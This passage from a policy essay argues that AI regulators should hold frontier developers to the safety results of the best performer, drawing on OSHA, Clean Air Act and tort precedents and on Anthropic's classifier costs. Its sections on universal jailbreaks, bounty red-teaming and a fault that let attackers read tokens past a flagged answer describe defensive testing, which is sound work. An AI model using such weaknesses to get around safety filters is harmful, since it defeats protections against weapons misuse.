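For some abilities, it may be impossible for any highly capable open model to pass. Moonshot's modest cut suggests that hacking is one of them, since a developer may be unable to remove much hacking ability without making the model worse at coding. The rule would then prevent companies from publishing the weights of their best coding models, and defenders of openness would object that it was equal only in form. But the restriction would be based on a measured danger, and a developer could still offer the model through its own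 service until it found a better safeguard.

Someone also has to be responsible for models that other people modify. Tse and colleagues write that, under EU rules, a company that significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks becomes responsible as its provider. They consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone alters an open model to do harm. A criminal who removes the safeguards is unlikely to report to a regulator, so the original developer should at least have to show, before release, that it tested for changes such a person could foreseeably make.

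## What the practice costs, and for whom

A developer that cannot object on the basis of its business model or release method may still say that it cannot afford to do what the best performer does. How far a regulator should accept this depends partly on the kind of cost, because some costs grow with a company's sales and others barely change as sales grow.

### Four kinds of cost

Building tests for dangerous abilities, paying auditors and protecting model weights from theft are mostly fixed costs, which change little with a company's sales. Running costs rise with use, because a filter needs computing power for every request it checks and staff have to review some of what it flags. Lost business also tends to grow with sales, whether customers leave because a filter refuses harmless requests or a delayed launch postpones income. Disclosure hurts a company when rivals learn something useful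 from it, which depends more on how far ahead the company is than on its revenue.

A $20 million evaluation programme would cost 0.04% of revenue for a developer with annual sales of $50 billion and 10% for one with annual sales of $200 million. A filter would cost the two developers more similar shares of their revenue. The table assumes that each spends half its revenue on the computing that answers customers' requests.

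| Practice | Developer with $50bn in revenue | Developer with $200m in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation programme costing $20m | 0.04% | 10% |
| Filter that adds 23.7% to computing | 12% ($5.9bn) | 12% ($24m) |
| Filter that adds 1% to computing | 0.5% ($250m) | 0.5% ($1m) |

The smaller developer can fairly complain that the evaluation programme, but not the filter, is a heavier burden for it than for its rival.

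### How one safeguard became cheaper

The two filter figures come from Anthropic, which trains small models called classifiers to spot and block conversations about making weapons. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that a version aimed at chemical weapons added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 38 more refusals in every 10,000 requests. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

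An earlier prototype had refused far more. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The company's central estimate is that the participants spent 4,720 hours on it. Even at $200 an hour, that time would cost less than $1 million, and the cost would not depend on how many customers the finished filter served.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an older system with three newer ones:

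| System | Computing, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, which checks questions and answers separately | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one if needed | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a stronger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

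The final system's probe is a simple calculation on internal values the model already produces as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The paper's headline claim of a 40-fold reduction in computing uses as its baseline whichever of the four systems needs the most. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's extra computing at roughly 1% of what it takes to run the model.

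All of these figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product. The fall in computing use is so large that a moderate error would hardly matter, but the fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic's reported 87% drop compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. In the new comparison, the older system refused only 0.073% of requests, and both intermediate versions refused fewer than the final one.

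The improvement in security is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain some of the difference. Still, there is no sign that the final system, which needs less computing, is weaker than the older one. A developer that rejected such filters in 2025 because they needed too much computing would now need a different reason.

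### Why the leader's costs can mislead

A developer that copies these classifiers could spend much less than Anthropic did. Anthropic built an expensive system, then a more expensive one, before it found the cheap design. It has since published how to train the probe and combine its score with the classifier's, so another developer can skip the earlier versions.

The leader's lost business can also be a poor guide to what a practice would cost if every developer adopted it, because some of the loss comes from acting alone. Anthropic, for example, risked losing customers over its data-storage rule when competitors did not adopt the same rule.

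But copying the practice can also take more resources than the leader's figures suggest. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of their method to protect the system. Their paper has more than 40 authors, and a small developer may not have 40 people working on safety. Anthropic could also adapt its own small models and test them on thousands of attacks it had collected. Even with those advantages, a software fault in the first round of testing let attackers read up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A less experienced team might not notice such a fault.

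The 1% figure also depends on the size of the model the filter protects. Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4, which costs far more to run than the classifier. If a developer's main model were no bigger than the classifier, rereading 5.5% of its traffic could increase its computing by up to about 5%. A developer that sells mainly to chemists should also expect more wrong refusals than Anthropic's average, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

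A regulator should therefore treat what the leader originally spent on a practice as only a starting point, and ask what the practice would cost a particular developer that begins today with everything the leader has published.

### Estimates for testing and compliance

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a draft of the EU's AI Act would cost developers. The organisation was campaigning for stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had an interest in showing that compliance was cheap. Its figures are useful mainly for how little they rise with the size of the model:

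| Cost per model | Model costing €61m to build | Model costing €2bn to build |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External tests | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.4m |
| Share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The larger model costs 33 times as much to build as the smaller one but only 1.7 times as much to check. For the smaller model, The Future Society assumed that internal testing would take five extra people three months at San Francisco salaries. Non-profits and academics did most external testing at the time, so there was no real market price for it, and The Future Society based its estimate on expert advice and costs in other regulated industries. It counted only the work the law would add to what leading developers already did, so a company that had never tested for dangerous abilities would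 have to pay for more work.

Complying with the final rules probably costs more than this estimate. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU Code's safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Developers that sign it must assess at least four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation) and repeat the assessment before major updates. Five people could struggle to do all this in three months. But CSET thinks developers are unlikely to build separate models for Europe. If so, they can spread the cost of compliance over their worldwide sales.

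The Future Society's estimate leaves out filters, lost sales and the protection of model weights. Comparable public figures are hard to find for weight security or for compliance with California's SB 53. Compliance probably costs much less, because publishing a safety framework, as SB 53 requires, is mostly paperwork for a developer that already follows one. The cost of protecting weights depends on whether the likely thief is a criminal or a hostile government. A developer that says it can't afford this protection should give the regulator its figures, in confidence if necessary.

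### A practice can be affordable and not worth having

A company's revenue shows whether it can pay for a practice, but not how much good the practice does. Suppose the $20 million evaluation programme would reduce the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point, preventing $100 million of harm on average. The programme is worth having even if it takes 10% of a small developer's revenue, because other people would suffer most of that harm.

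Suppose the small developer lets only a few vetted laboratories use its model, and the programme would reduce the chance of disaster by only 0.1 percentage points. The programme would then prevent $10 million of harm but cost $20 million. It would also cost the $50 billion company more than the harm it prevented if that company's model were too weak to help an attacker much. The larger company could easily afford the programme, but the money would do more good elsewhere.

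The value of a precaution depends on what the model can do and who can reach it, not on the developer's size. A small company with a dangerous model may need a cheaper method or outside help to afford precautions that are clearly worth having. If it can find neither, it can restrict access to the model.

### What an industry can afford

American workplace-safety law has long distinguished between what firms are technically able to do and what they can afford. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", and its rules must be both technically and economically feasible.

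In 1978 OSHA lowered the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, issued the main ruling on that limit in *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1980). It held that OSHA may require what "only the most technologically advanced plants" have achieved, even if only in some operations and some of the time. OSHA can also require a level that nobody has reached, if it shows a reasonable possibility that the typical firm could reach it in most operations. One lead refining plant had consistently kept its air between 50 and 100 micrograms, and the court said this near-success could be enough evidence that the limit was technically feasible.

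This is close to the best-performer argument, but the court did not let OSHA extend it across different industries. It accepted OSHA's evidence for only ten industries and sent the agency back to do more work on 38 others. When the D.C. Circuit (1991) reviewed some of that work, OSHA was relying mainly on two metal foundries with better controls than most. Neither had met the limit in every operation, but the agency argued that they showed what other foundries could do because their equipment was conventional and easy to buy. The court upheld OSHA's conclusion. A regulator could similarly ask whether other companies can buy, hire or build what an AI developer's practice requires.

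The affordability test applies to the industry as a whole. OSHA must estimate the costs and show that they probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, "even if it does portend disaster for some marginal firms". For lead smelters, OSHA calculated that an interim limit of 100 micrograms would cost at most 0.6 cents per pound of lead, and that smelters could raise prices by a cent. In 1991 the court accepted the 50-microgram limit for copper smelters, although complying would take nearly 40% of their combined profits before tax relief. But it rejected OSHA's finding for makers of brass and bronze ingots because the evidence was too weak. According to ISHN's *Silica rule survives legal challenge*, judges applied the same tests to silica dust in 2017 and held that objectors must do more than show that some firms cannot comply.

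The cotton industry argued that OSHA should also have to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), reading "feasible" as "capable of being done" and holding that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of cost. The rule limited cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, and OSHA estimated that it would cost $656.5 million. The agency accepted that some marginal employers might close, but its consultants had concluded that even a stricter version costing $2.7 billion would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole.

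OSHA's cost estimate was imprecise, partly because the industry refused to hand over its survey data. The Supreme Court held that the agency acted reasonably in using the best estimate it had. An AI regulator with similar powers would not need to wait for developers to disclose their security costs. It could also correct their figures, as OSHA did in the lead case when it excluded money companies had to spend anyway to meet other rules or the old limit. A developer's security team protects its trade secrets as well as the public, so it would be wrong to count the whole team as a cost of safety regulation.

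The affordability test is harder to apply to frontier AI. A large industry can lose some weak firms and remain competitive, but if three of a dozen frontier AI developers closed, the survivors would have much more power. A practice can also pass the test while doing very little good, so an AI regulator would still have to weigh the benefits, which the Supreme Court said OSHA did not need to do.

### Lighter duties for small companies

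Under the AI Office's Code of Practice, small and medium-sized developers, and somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps, may file less detailed reports on their models, but only to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. The Code has no similar general allowance for weaker safeguards, and its principles tie efforts to assess and reduce risks to how serious the risks are.

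The lead rules offer a precedent for going further. OSHA found that a limit of 50 micrograms would cripple small foundries, so it allowed 75 for those with fewer than 20 workers. A small AI developer could likewise argue for weaker safeguards if the full ones would put it out of business. Fixed costs do favour large companies, and a rule that left only two or three developers in the market could make AI more expensive and concentrate power over it.

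However, the people most at risk in a foundry are its own workers, so a foundry with 15 employees exposes about 15 people. An AI developer with 15 employees could have a million users, and any of them might use its model to harm people with no connection to the company. Weaker safeguards at small developers would also attract the users that larger developers turn away. A large company might also release a risky model through a small subsidiary to qualify for the lower standard.

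These objections rule out generally requiring weaker safeguards of small developers, but a regulator can still spare them unnecessary work. It could let any company run a cheap screening test first and require the full evaluation only if the model comes close to a dangerous level. When a developer can't yet afford a safeguard it needs, the regulator could follow the example of the lead rules, which required an employer that couldn't reach the limit with ventilation and similar controls to get as close as it could and give workers respirators. A developer without a good filter could likewise offer its most capable model only to vetted customers until it has one.

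### Sharing the fixed costs

Small developers could also share a testing facility. The AI Office's Code encourages this in principle, since its signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. Suppose $15 million of the $20 million programme goes to tests and equipment that any developer could use, and $5 million goes to testing one company's models. If ten small developers split the $15 million equally, each pays $1.5 million for the shared facility and $5 million to test its own models, or $6.5 million in total. For a company with $200 million in revenue, the cost falls from 10% of revenue to a little over 3%.

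Government institutes already do some of this work for several companies. The British and American institutes that assessed Kimi K3 also attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A public facility could charge small developers less and would have less to gain than a rival from what it learned about their models. But if ten companies rely on the same tests, all ten will overlook any danger those tests miss. The facility should therefore let outside researchers look for gaps in its tests, and developers should still test for risks specific to their own products.

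Developers can share questions about biological weapons, examples of attacks and perhaps a separate classifier. But each developer would have to train its own probe, because a probe reads the internal values of one particular model, and protect its own weights wherever it stores them.

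## Writing the expectation into a rule

Once a regulator has found a practice worth spreading, it has to write a rule that requires it. Companies may get to decide what the rule means if it only requires "best practices", but naming one company's method would force a developer with a better method to abandon its own. Existing laws that refer to good performers differ mainly in how many companies must follow a practice before the rest have to match it, and in who has to prove that a company is a special case.

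### Best practice and state of the art in the EU

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, often requires "appropriate" measures. Its glossary defines that word using two others:

| Term | Meaning in the Code | Can one developer's practice qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The methods that providers of the riskiest models accept as best at a given time | Only once the others accept it |
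| State of the art | The "forefront" of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Yes, and so can a method that no company uses yet |
| Appropriate | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something newer | Yes, if it works |

The first recital, part of the Code's introductory principles, says that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a developer can "conclusively" rule out the risk with something less advanced. Suppose one developer has software that finds weaknesses in its safeguards much faster than people can, while everyone else uses human testers. Human testing is the accepted best practice, but the software may be the state of the art. If it is, a developer that keeps using human testers would have to show that they are enough to rule out the risk.

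This is close to a duty to match the best performer, but "often" leaves room for argument, and a recital mainly guides how people read the commitments. Some of the commitments are firmer and require signatories to have a state-of-the-art safety framework and to use state-of-the-art techniques to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards withstand attack.

A developer has to record why it chose a particular method and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. The Office could therefore ask a developer why it still uses human testers. This resembles a comply-or-explain duty, except that the explanation can stay private, so rivals and researchers who know of a better method cannot challenge it.

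Another weakness of the Code's definition of best practice is that it covers only what AI companies accept, and they are well behind banks and nuclear operators in risk governance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) partly makes up for this. It interprets the commitment to give named people responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into a checklist.

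The Code lets a developer skip the independent external evaluation and the public summary of its model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The new model must not score noticeably higher in general or dangerous abilities, and its developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm.

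The developer must also know the reference model well. The Code presumes this if the developer built the model or has all the information needed to assess it, including the weights. OpenAI could therefore use one of its own older models as the reference, but probably not a closed model from Anthropic. The rule saves work on models that add little risk, but it does not push developers to improve, because an old model with mediocre safeguards can be the reference unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

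### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2, 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to make changes and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

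The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), whereas the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the Office's AI safety unit. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

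Developers cannot assume that following the Code will protect them, because according to the AI Office's text, it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. But a small office will struggle to prove that a dozen companies are behind the state of the art in many practices. It would do better to pick a few practices where the leader's advantage is large and easy to measure.

### California, New York and Congress

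California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their safety frameworks must describe how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could satisfy this requirement with an honest account of a weak approach. The word "consensus" also excludes a practice that only the best performer follows.

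New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, requires a similar description from January 1, 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that test, a court could have asked whether a developer had ignored a precaution its rivals took. The final law mainly covers disclosure and reporting.

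Congress has considered several ways to replace state AI laws with national ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would set duties based on a developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws but create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

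None of these proposals had displaced the state laws by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections but thinks the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could produce a federal standard. A federal duty of care would matter more for comparisons between developers than another disclosure rule, because a court would have to decide how much care is enough.

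### Pollution limits taken from the best plants

American pollution law goes much further than any of these AI rules. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic emissions from large industrial sources according to what the cleanest ones achieve. For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of the plants the EPA has data on. If there are fewer than 30 plants of that kind, the EPA averages the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA cannot use cost to justify a limit looser than these minimums, but it considers cost when deciding whether to set a stricter limit.

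With only a dozen frontier developers, an AI regulator copying this law would set the standard for existing developers at the average of the best five. If those five fix serious flaws in 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 days, the standard would be 6 days, and the two slowest of them would have to speed up. A newcomer would have to match the fastest developer's 2 days.

New plants get the stricter limit partly because designing controls into a plant is cheaper than adding them later. Some AI safeguards are similar. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data only before training a model. A regulator could therefore hold new models to the best performer's standard and existing ones to the average of the best five. Developers replace their models so often that the stricter standard would soon cover most of the models in use.

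The EPA can divide an industry into subcategories by class, type or size, and set a separate limit for each. This is useful when plants really differ, but it could become a way to excuse the dirtiest ones. The D.C. Circuit has limited this power in several cases. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2007), it struck down a special subcategory for wood-products plants that the EPA considered low-risk, because the law did not allow exemptions based on low risk. In *U.S. Sugar v. EPA* (2016), the EPA had grouped industrial boilers by fuel but, when picking the best performers, ignored some that burned a mixture of fuels. The court held that the EPA had to consider every boiler in the group.

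An AI regulator should follow the second ruling. If it groups developers of open-weight models separately, it should not leave out the most careful developer for being unusual. The first ruling fits AI less well. A model that cannot help anyone make a weapon does not need an expensive filter, so an AI law should allow exemptions based on measured risk.

Results also vary from day to day, even at the best plants. If a plant averages 10 units of pollution but sometimes emits 14, it would sometimes break a limit of 10 that was based on its own performance. The EPA therefore calculates an upper limit that the average best performer should be able to meet in 99% of future tests. The D.C. Circuit asked the agency in 2013 to explain how this still reflected what the best plants achieve, and accepted the explanation in 2016. In a 2007 case about brick kilns, *Sierra Club v. EPA*, the court had ruled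 that the agency could not estimate the best performers' variability from that of the worst performers without showing that the two were related.

The same ruling shows a danger in copying the law too closely. Some kilns had low emissions partly because their clay was cleaner, and the court held that the EPA could not consider only pollution controls. The plants with the lowest emissions set the minimum, even if they were lucky. An AI law should let the regulator set aside the part of a leading developer's result that comes from such luck, such as having few criminals among its users.

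The EPA can base a water pollution limit on a single plant's performance. The Clean Water Act requires many factories to meet limits based on the "best available technology economically achievable". In *Kennecott v. EPA* (1985), another federal appeals court described the plant that sets this standard as a "beacon" showing what is possible. The EPA must still show that the technology is available to the industry and affordable.

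A factory can ask for a different limit if it is "fundamentally different" from those the EPA studied. It must prove a difference in something other than cost, and the new limit can be only as lenient as that difference justifies. The request must generally rely on information the factory gave the EPA while the agency was writing the rule, so companies have a reason to raise their objections early. The U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *EPA v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980), about an earlier set of limits, that a plant could not get an exception just because it could not afford to comply. The EPA considers ability to pay for the industry as a whole, when it sets the limit.

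These laws are the best model for AI outcomes that can be measured as easily as pollution, such as how often testers get past a filter. They would work badly for a practice such as hosting evaluators, where it is unclear what number to limit.

### When a whole industry is too slow

A court can also hold a company to a better practice after someone has been harmed. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Radio stations had broadcast warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Other tugs had heard the forecasts and taken shelter. The tugs' owner argued in its defence that tug companies did not generally supply radios.

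The appeals court rejected this defence in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so common practice could not be the final test of reasonable care. Suitable radios were cheap and fairly reliable, and some tug owners had already installed them. Hand concluded that these owners "were right, and the others too slack".

An AI case could follow the same reasoning. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan an attack, and the model's developer had no filter even though a rival had published a design that increased computing by only about 1%. The developer could not defend itself by showing that most companies also had no such filter. A claim that the developer should have hosted evaluators would be much weaker, because the claimant would have to prove that the evaluators would probably have prevented the attack. Causation was easier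 to prove in the tugs' case, because a captain who heard the forecast would have stayed in port.

Gregory Smith, Karlyn Stanley and colleagues at RAND warned in *Liability for Harms from AI Systems* (2024) that developers who do not follow industry-leading safety practices may face much more liability. But courts usually judge doctors, unlike tug owners, by what is customary in their profession. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), the law professor Bryan Choi considers whether AI developers should be judged the same way. He favours strict liability for now, which would make developers pay for harm even if they were careful. He would apply the professional standard only later, and only to matters on which experts cannot agree. If courts judged developers by custom too early, a slow industry would set its own standard, which Hand wanted to prevent.

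An advantage of negligence law is that nobody has to define the best practice in advance. But a catastrophe may cause more damage than any company can pay for, and the claimant has to find out what the developer's competitors were doing, which is hard if those competitors keep their safeguards secret.

### Anthropic's promise to match its competitors

A developer can also write a rule for itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, gives three scenarios:

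| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
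| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at comparable or lower effort or cost | To make a "significant effort" to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here roughly means able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

In the third scenario, Anthropic promises to learn from the best performer, and parts of this promise are well designed. It depends on what the competitor has done rather than promised. It applies to one safeguard at a time, so a competitor that is worse overall can still set the standard for that safeguard. Anthropic promises to match the safeguard's performance, which leaves it free to use a different method.

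The condition about cost is less sensible. Suppose a competitor spends $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent $200 million of expected harm at Anthropic, but Anthropic would have to spend $20 million to match it. The safeguard is clearly worth having, but Anthropic could say the promise does not apply because its cost is double the competitor's. A sound rule would compare the cost with the harm prevented. It is also unclear whether the competitor's cost includes inventing the safeguard. If it does, most safeguards will meet the condition, because copying a safeguard usually costs less than inventing one.

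The promise has no deadline and would be hard for Anthropic to break, because the company itself decides whether the evidence is "strong", the improvement "significant" and its own effort sufficient. It does not promise to look for better safeguards elsewhere, and its yearly outside review still covers only procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that the reports and plans Anthropic introduced in February increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

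The company can also change the promise. Its board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the February update, points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise its commitments. SB 53 penalizes companies that violate their published frameworks, but that may not help here. According to the policy, Anthropic handles the California law in separate documents. Even if the law covered the appendix, it would be hard to prove that an effort was not "significant".

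The second scenario includes a firm promise to delay, but only if every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, so a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise. Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". This is a serious argument against unilateral delay but a poor reason for having no deadline in the third scenario, because a safeguard no more burdensome than what a competitor already has in place should rarely delay Anthropic for long.

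Anthropic also keeps the option of delaying in other circumstances. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company willing to do this could reasonably promise at least that, within a few months of learning about a better safeguard, it will publish its decision on whether to adopt it and by when.

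### A model clause

A regulator could combine the most useful parts of these rules in a clause like this:

1. The regulator may set a standard once an independent evaluator has confirmed that at least one developer follows a safety practice and has measured the result.
2. The regulator must publish evidence that the result reduces a serious risk, that other developers could achieve it, and that the benefit justifies what it would cost them today.
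3. The standard is the leader's measured result, with an allowance for chance variation and for any advantage the leader did not create. It applies to every developer whose model could cause the harm in question.
4. A developer may use any method that achieves the standard, on the same test or on one that the regulator accepts as equally demanding.
5. A developer may apply for an exception if a circumstance it did not choose prevents it from meeting the standard. It must prove this and limit the risk in another way. Lack of money and the conduct of competitors are not grounds.
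6. The regulator sets a deadline based on how long the work takes. Until a developer complies, it must follow interim limits on who can use the model.
7. The standard expires after two years unless the regulator renews it with current evidence.

The regulator has to prove its case first, because it is asking other companies to change. The burden of proof then moves to the developer, which knows its own product best. As in water law, the regulator considers cost when it sets the standard, but cost does not excuse an individual company from meeting it.

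The two-year limit exists because methods change quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it about every two years. An AI regulator that copied the EPA's habit of keeping pollution limits for many years could end up requiring a filter that attackers had already learned to beat.

### A worked case

Anthropic has a practice that might qualify. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal in October. It had built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

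The clause does not apply yet, because Anthropic judged the comparison itself. Suppose the regulator asks the British AI Security Institute to check it. The institute's experts have found 20 serious weaknesses in a deliberately weakened copy of Anthropic's filter. The institute gives Anthropic's system a month to attack the copy, without telling the company what the weaknesses are, and the system finds 16 of them.

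The regulator has now verified which developer leads, but it should not require every developer to find 16 of the 20 weaknesses, because a system that finds 80% on average will often find fewer than 16 by chance. With a pass mark of 13, a system as good as Anthropic's would fail only about 3% of the time, but one that finds just half of all weaknesses would pass about 13% of the time. If the institute used 100 weaknesses and a pass mark of 72, each kind of mistake would happen about 2% of the time or less. The larger test is worth paying for if a company could be fined for failing.

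The regulator also has to show that other developers could use the method and that it is worth the cost. It could ask a second developer to try it, or hire an outside team to build a similar system from published research. If only Anthropic's staff could make it work, the regulator should wait or require a lower result. Finding weaknesses helps only if someone fixes them, so the standard should also require developers to fix every serious one they find before releasing the model.

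Suppose the regulator publishes the standard and gives developers six months. Four of them respond:

| Developer | Its argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A large company with human testers | Its testers find as many weaknesses as the software | Accepted if they pass the same test |
| A start-up with 30 employees | It cannot afford to build such a system | No exception, but it can hire an outside team or join a shared service |
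| A developer of open-weight models | Anyone who downloads its model can remove the filter | It must pass an equally demanding test of what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning |
| A company with a weak model | Its model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon | The standard does not apply if an independent screening test confirms this |

The start-up may need longer than six months to find a testing team. Until then, the interim limits would restrict its model to vetted customers, and the lost business would give it a reason to finish the work.

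## How the leader and the others respond

When regulators base their targets on the best performer, that company has a reason to look worse than it is, and its rivals have a reason to stop it from improving. A company may also support a strict rule because the rule hurts competitors, or comply formally without changing what it does. Economists have studied the first two responses in utilities and in laboratory experiments. The evidence about AI developers comes mostly from safety frameworks that companies have published and later rewritten.

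### Hiding good results

Suppose an electricity company cuts its costs by 10% and the regulator then cuts the company's prices by 10% at the next review. The next time the company finds a saving, it may delay it or not report it. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche (2003), in *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation*, say it arises because regulators cannot promise to ignore what they have learned about a company's costs.

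Shleifer's rule avoids the problem because a company's target depends only on other companies' results. Matching the best does not avoid it. Suppose developer A fixes serious flaws in 4 days, B in 8 and C in 12, and A finds a way to do it in 2:

| How the regulator sets A's target | Target while A takes 4 days | Target once A takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Average of B and C (Shleifer's rule) | 10 days | 10 days |
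| Best of all three | 4 days | 2 days |
| Best of the other two | 8 days | 8 days |

If the target is the best result of all three developers, A gets no credit for improving and has to keep fixing flaws in 2 days, even if its next product makes that harder. A would be safer if it kept reporting 4 days. Leaving A's own result out of A's target removes most of this incentive, although A's target will still fall to 2 days if B catches up.

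Faure-Grimaud and Reiche show that comparing companies can, in theory, remove the ratchet effect even when the regulator can't make long-term promises. In their model, the regulator pays companies' costs, so a company with low costs is tempted to claim high ones. Suppose the false claim is worth $30 million to it over the years, and there is an 80% chance that two companies have the same level of costs. The regulator charges a company that claims high costs $40 million if the other reports low costs, and pays it $10 million if the other also reports high costs. A company that truthfully reports high costs breaks even on average, while one that lies expects to lose $30 million, which cancels its gain from the lie.

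If the chance of having the same costs is only 60%, the charge has to rise to $90 million and the payment to $60 million. An AI regulator could hardly use such a scheme, because it would sometimes have to take tens of millions of dollars from an honest developer whose rival happened to have lower safeguard costs. But the regulator could ask for more evidence when a developer claims costs far above those of similar companies.

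There is no well-documented case of an AI developer hiding a good safety result, though a successful attempt would be hard to detect. Anthropic's old safety framework created a similar incentive to hide dangerous abilities. As GovAI points out, the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds, because it would then have to add very costly safeguards or pause. Anthropic (2026) says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

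Leading companies can also change the comparison itself. Norway's electricity regulator bases part of each local network's revenue on the costs of the most efficient networks. After a 2013 reform, it compared 112 networks, only seven of which were on the efficiency frontier, and the same few appeared there almost every year. Agrell and Teusch (2020), in *Predictability and strategic behavior under frontier regulation*, looked for mergers that could exploit this. When an efficient network merges with a less efficient one, its own result disappears from the comparison, and the standard can become easier to meet.

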